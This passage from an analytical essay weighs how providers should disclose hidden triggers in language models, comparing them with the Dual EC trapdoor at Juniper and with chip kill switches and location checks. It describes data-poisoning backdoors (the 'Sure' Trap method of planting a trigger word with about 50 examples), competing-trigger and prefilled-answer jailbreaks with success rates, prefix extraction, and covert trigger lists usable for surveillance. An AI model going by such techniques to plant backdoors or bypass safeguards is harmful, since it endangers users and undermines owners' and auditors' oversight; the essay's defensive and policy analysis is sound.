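Separate findings about cryptography already in use stayed unpublished. On 2 December, three US government bodies responsible for cybersecurity (ONCD, NSA, and CISA) announced that American AI companies had disclosed such discoveries, and that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to the new standards. Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the agency did not specify which systems the discoveries affected.

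Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had promptly reported them to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but said that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

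There is a good case for withholding the method here. Defenders can respond without it, because the remedy is to switch to different mathematics whatever the details of the attack. The switch is also slow. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, so many organisations would probably not have been ready within a 90-day deadline.

Partial disclosure also has drawbacks. Rumours had circulated for days before the announcement, and Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks that much of the early talk misread remarks by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. On 30 November Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, had no inside knowledge and could only offer general guidance, such as that a publishable result is very different from one that breaks real traffic. When the official warning came, Matishak and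 Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not tell whether it referred to the lattice papers. The NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods without saying that anyone had weakened them. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly.

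The companies could have avoided some of this confusion by including in their first warning the sentence that distinguished the secret findings from the lattice papers. It gave attackers almost no useful information. Revealing that a weakness exists encourages others to look for it, but a vague warning does that too and gives defenders less information.

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports caution about disclosure but distinguishes it from slowing research, which would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the distinction holds regardless. A provider that relies on a hidden trigger may therefore delay publishing an attack on it but has no good reason to stop people from looking for one.

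The parallel is imperfect because a provider can replace a prefix, unlike a mathematical fact. But a new prefix won't protect model weights that have already been released, just as better encryption won't protect data that adversaries have already copied. The NSA warned that they are collecting encrypted data now to decrypt later.

### A disclosure plan for a safety trigger

Suppose a provider uses the method from Wang and colleagues on its fine-tuning service, with a different random prefix for each customer, and keeps all the models on its own servers. It could divide the information like this.

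| Information | Public | Customers | Independent auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the trigger exists, and how it works | At launch | At launch | Before launch |
| Test results | At launch | At launch | Before launch, with the raw data |
| The prefixes | After retirement | After retirement | Before launch, for a sample of models |
| A new failure | After the repair, or after 90 days | At once, in general terms, if they need to act | At once, in full |

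The published results should include the bad ones. Based on the experiments on Llama 2, an honest provider would report that about 4% to 5% of harmful questions get through with the prefix and 26% without it. A customer who trains in a competing trigger can get up to 27% through, and a jailbreak that supplies the opening words of the answer gets 95% through. The provider would also have to test what happens when a customer knows the prefix. Attackers would learn from these figures that a competing trigger is worth trying, but they can already learn that from Li and Kim's paper.

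Auditors should receive the prefixes only for the models they test, through a channel that the provider's ordinary staff cannot read. The provider can publish a cryptographic hash of each prefix at launch to show that it has not swapped prefixes after the audit. A hash is a short code computed from the prefix, and nobody can practically recover the prefix's 150 random tokens from it. When the provider retires a prefix, it publishes the prefix so that anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one published at launch.

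Suppose a researcher reports that one customer's model can be made to repeat its prefix. The provider confirms the report, tells the auditors, and retrains that model with a new prefix. Each customer has a different prefix, so the leaked one is useless against the others, but the trick for extracting it can still be used on their models. The provider must therefore block the trick, for instance by filtering the prefix out of replies, and then replace any other prefix that appears from its logs to have leaked. Before publishing, it should warn other providers that use the same method. If attackers are already using the trick, the wait before publication should be closer to seven days than 90.

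A new prefix does not protect against a competing trigger. If the provider has found no remedy for such a failure by day 90, it should publish the general form of the attack and its measured success rate, withhold the working examples, and stop counting the trigger as protection against that attack. The auditors can check whether the examples are too dangerous to release.

If somebody steals the weights of one of these models, a new prefix won't protect the stolen copy. The provider should then tell the affected customer, the auditors and the public that the weights were stolen and that the trigger does not make the copy safe.

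## Whether a hidden mechanism can be turned against its owner or users

A secret mechanism can keep working for someone other than its owner. The disclosure plan for a safety trigger overlooks this risk because it is based on the assumption that the worst a trigger can do is stop working. The best-documented example of this risk comes from cryptography, where an intruder changed who could read the traffic encrypted by firewalls from the American company Juniper Networks.

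### The suspected trapdoor in Dual EC

Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't predict. A device produces them with a random number generator, a program that stretches a small secret number, called its state, into a long stream of random-looking output. Dual EC is a generator that the NSA designed and NIST published as a standard in 2006. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Anyone can multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody had published a practical way to work back from the result to the number. In simplified form, if s is the current state,

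output = x(sQ) and next state = x(sP)

where x means the first coordinate of a point. Now suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

d · (sQ) = s · (dQ) = sP

so that person can multiply the point behind one output by d, get the next state, and predict everything the generator produces afterwards. The generator holds back two of the 32 bytes in each coordinate, which leaves at most 65,536 possibilities to try. Whoever chooses Q can easily choose it so as to know d.

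Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the weakness in Dual EC in 2007. In September 2013 the *New York Times*, drawing on documents from Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had built it in on purpose. NIST then withdrew its recommendation of Dual EC.

### How an intruder took over Juniper's firewalls

*Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs what happened at Juniper from dozens of versions of its firewall software. The same group published a longer account in 2016, *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*. Juniper adopted Dual EC in 2008 with two apparent precautions. It used its own Q instead of the standard one, and it passed Dual EC's output through a second generator, which should have hidden the values an eavesdropper needs.

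The first precaution helps only if nobody knows d for the new Q, and Juniper has never explained how it chose that point. The second precaution had no effect because of a programming error. The loop that was supposed to run the second generator shared a counter with the Dual EC routine, which had already set the counter past the loop's end, so the loop never ran. The firewalls used raw Dual EC output, and the laboratory that certified them did not notice.

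The same release lengthened the random values that a firewall sends at the start of a connection from 20 bytes to 32. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes to recover the state, so the old length would have prevented the attack. With the new length, anyone who knew d could record a connection, work out the firewall's private key and, in many configurations, decrypt the traffic. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. Nobody outside Juniper can say whether anyone ever knew the d corresponding to Juniper's Q.

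In 2012 an intruder got into Juniper's source code, replaced Q with a different point, and changed the expected output of the generator's self-test to match. Juniper shipped the intruder's Q in official releases until December 2015. In October 2013, after NIST's withdrawal, Juniper assured customers that its own Q and the second generator should protect them. By then the intruder had already replaced Juniper's Q, and the second generator had never run.

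Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found unauthorised code. Its first fix restored the old Q, and it committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings. To confirm the attack, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted a recorded connection in each of three configurations.

As a secret key, d was excellent. It was practically impossible to guess or to extract from the device, and the rest of the design was public. This protected Juniper's customers from an attacker trying to find d, but the intruder instead replaced the public value that matched d with one that matched a different secret key. The change was tiny, and the output still looked random to anyone without the new key, so testing the output could not have revealed the substitution. According to Checkoway and colleagues, an intruder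 who wants such access to a product without a trapdoor must generally make a series of invasive changes, which someone is more likely to notice.

The NSA used the phrase "nobody but us" for access that only its own side could use. Its Clipper chip of 1993 was an attempt to provide this. The chip encrypted communications and stored each encryption key in a form that the US government could unlock. The backdoor was public from the start, so the arguments against it were about who might gain control of it and whether users would trust a product that contained it.

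### Switches and location checks in AI chips

In August 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, cited Clipper in arguing against backdoors and kill switches. A Chinese regulator had summoned the company over alleged backdoors, as MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) reports, and some American policymakers were proposing built-in controls that could disable chips remotely. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* asserts that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and argues that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control, in chips that also run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. The company accepted features like remote wiping on a phone because they are optional software that the user controls.

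Nvidia had a commercial reason to reassure Chinese buyers, but the Juniper case supports its argument against kill switches. If a chip already contains a switch, an intruder only needs to gain control of it. Announcing the switch would let customers decide whether to accept the risk, but it would not protect them from a stolen key or a corrupt employee.

Supporters of chip security legislation mostly want to know where chips are. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 of them were smuggled into the country in 2024 and 2025. The proposed Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a mechanism for verifying whether exported chips have gone somewhere forbidden. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite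 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), this could mean inspecting sites, having companies attest to where their chips are, or having the chips respond to location signals, none of which would let anyone switch a chip off.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this".

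A location check based on signals can be entirely public and still work. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

distance to the chip ≤ 200 km × (delay in milliseconds) / 2

and a reply after one millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometres. A smuggler who knows exactly how this works can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away, but can't make it arrive sooner. The chip does need a secret key with which to sign its reply, or another machine near the server could answer for it.

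Inspections can also follow public rules, with only the date kept secret. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to the "periodic" audits in the version of the act that a House committee passed in March, because owners could prepare for them by moving smuggled chips elsewhere. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, and inspectors can choose a new date for each one.

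Nvidia now runs a location check itself, through its Fleet Intelligence software. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use the software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes a system that covers over 100,000 chips and uses server data and signal delays to locate them. Such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia gave no starting date.

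This matches only part of what Nvidia said in 2025. Customers know about the software, but it is no longer optional for these companies. A hijacked location check could still do harm, for example by revealing where a company keeps its machines or by making an honest owner look like a smuggler. But it couldn't turn off a hospital's scanner, so it makes little sense to treat tracking and disabling as one proposal.

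The Chip Security Act is close to passing. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed chip measures for the annual defence bill, his first public signal of support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last needed to attach the Act and two other bills, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Congress still has to vote on the whole package. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, wants any chip that leaves the country "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

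### A second key in a trained lock

Trained triggers are vulnerable to the same kind of substitution as Juniper's Q. The owner installs a lock like SudoLM with thousands of training examples, and a dishonest contractor could add some in which a different string also unlocks the medical answers. The model would still pass the owner's tests with the proper key and without any key.

An intruder might need very few examples. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) took harmful questions that a model refused, added a single word such as "xylophone" to the end of each, and trained the model to reply only "Sure". They added an equal number of harmful questions without the word, paired with refusals, and mixed both groups into a larger set of ordinary instructions. The training data contained no harmful answers.

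After training on about 50 of these examples, two small Llama models began nearly every reply with "Sure" when the question contained the trigger word, and they went on to give a harmful answer 60% to 80% of the time. Without the word, the smaller model did so less than 15% of the time. Increasing the whole training set from 1,000 to 10,000 examples made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also learned to reply "Sure", but stopped after that word. These models are old, so the threshold of 50 may not apply to current ones, but the experiment shows why checking training data for dangerous text is not enough.

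Tan and colleagues suggest that owners could use the same effect as a fingerprint, by registering a secret list of words and later checking which ones make a suspect model say "Sure". This would be a bad idea on the Llama models, because each word on the list would also be a jailbreak, and a leak would put the public at risk as well as the owner's claim. A fingerprint that made the model say a harmless word, such as "hedgehog", would avoid the risk to the public.

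### Claiming somebody else's model

Even a harmless fingerprint can support the false ownership claims that Li and Kim warn about. Suppose a company downloads a fingerprinted model, trains a second fingerprint into it and sells the result. If the original developer sues, the company can show its own fingerprint in the product just as convincingly.

The developer can answer by testing the version it first released, which responds only to the developer's own fingerprint. This is harder when both sides claim a third company's product and that product responds to both fingerprints, because the court then needs to know which fingerprint came first. A false claimant might not have to alter the model. If the model's weights are public, search tools can often find an input that makes it produce a chosen phrase, and the claimant could present that input as a fingerprint.

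A registry with reliable dates solves most of this problem, because someone who starts from a published model can only register after its release. To avoid the leaks that Xu and colleagues feared from a registry, the developer could register only a hash of each key, as with the safety prefixes, and reveal the key if a dispute arose.

Revealing the key still uses it up, as Li and Kim object. Copiers can then remove it, and anybody can train it into an unrelated model to make that model look stolen. A positive test therefore proves little about any model released after the dispute. An owner could prepare several keys and reveal one per dispute, but unlike the published fingerprints, the keys would need different templates and answers.

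### What an auditor can conclude from a trigger

An auditor who scans a downloaded model might find a ten-token string that makes it answer medical questions it otherwise refuses. The string could be the owner's key for doctors or a criminal's way around the safeguards. Both would look the same in the weights and in the model's behaviour, which is why Li and Kim call the mechanism "value-neutral". The auditor could tell them apart only with evidence from outside the model, such as the owner's records.

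Checks on training data have the same problem. Tan and colleagues recommend looking for many different prompts that share a one-token answer, and for text that recurs at the start or end of prompts. These checks are sensible against their attack, but they would also tend to flag a fingerprint that answers ten different keys with the same word, or a safety prefix in front of 11 refusals. A careful user who removes every suspicious trigger from a downloaded model would erase the developer's fingerprint without meaning to steal anything.

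Proponents such as Li and colleagues reply that intent and governance determine whether a trigger is a threat or a safety feature. They call for tools that list the triggers in a model, compare them with the owner's declared policies and detect any that don't belong. They also want owners to be able to change or remove triggers under explicit procedures.

If an owner gives auditors the trigger, or registers its hash before release, nobody can later claim that a newly discovered backdoor is a safeguard.

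But an auditor can't tell from a declaration whether it lists every trigger. Scanners miss some triggers, and learned triggers also respond to inputs that nobody intended, so an auditor who finds an unlisted string may not know whether it is a second backdoor or a near match for a declared one. If a developer promises that a model contains no triggers, any trigger the auditor finds breaks that promise. Allowing protective triggers removes this test and makes malicious ones somewhat easier to hide, even if the owner is honest and every declared trigger works. Juniper's use of Dual EC similarly gave an intruder something to modify.

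### Visible control tokens

Tan and colleagues also propose a design with no secret trigger. A developer would reserve a few special markers, such as one for read-only mode and one for tool use, and train the model to change modes when a marker appears. The developer would list the markers publicly, and log and test their effects. In tool mode, an ordinary program could restrict the model's output to a fixed format by blocking any token that would break it. This control wouldn't depend on what the model has learned. Their experiments tested the attack but not this design, so how well it would work is unknown.

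A provider probably loses little by making its safety trigger public. The provider controls the system prompt, and its software can delete the trigger, a reserved marker, from anything customers type or upload, so customers can't easily train the model to ignore it. A customer could still train a competing trigger into the model, but that attack also works when the original trigger is secret.

An unlocking trigger no longer restricts access once it is published, because anyone can use it. The owner could instead keep the secret outside the model. For example, doctors could log in with their own passwords through an ordinary program, which would then add a public marker to the prompt. This would not stop jailbreaks, and it would not work for released weights because it requires the owner to run the model.

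Fingerprints and traps do need secrets, but their owners can still announce that they exist and register hashes of the details.

Of the two, a trap is more worrying for users. Suppose a provider trains a model to raise a silent alert when a prompt resembles a request for help with a weapon. A government or a rogue employee could have the name of a banned newspaper added to the list of triggers, and people who typed that name would not notice. A hash of the list would not help them, because it shows only whether the list has changed, not what is on it. An independent reviewer would have to read the list and check that the model has no other triggers.
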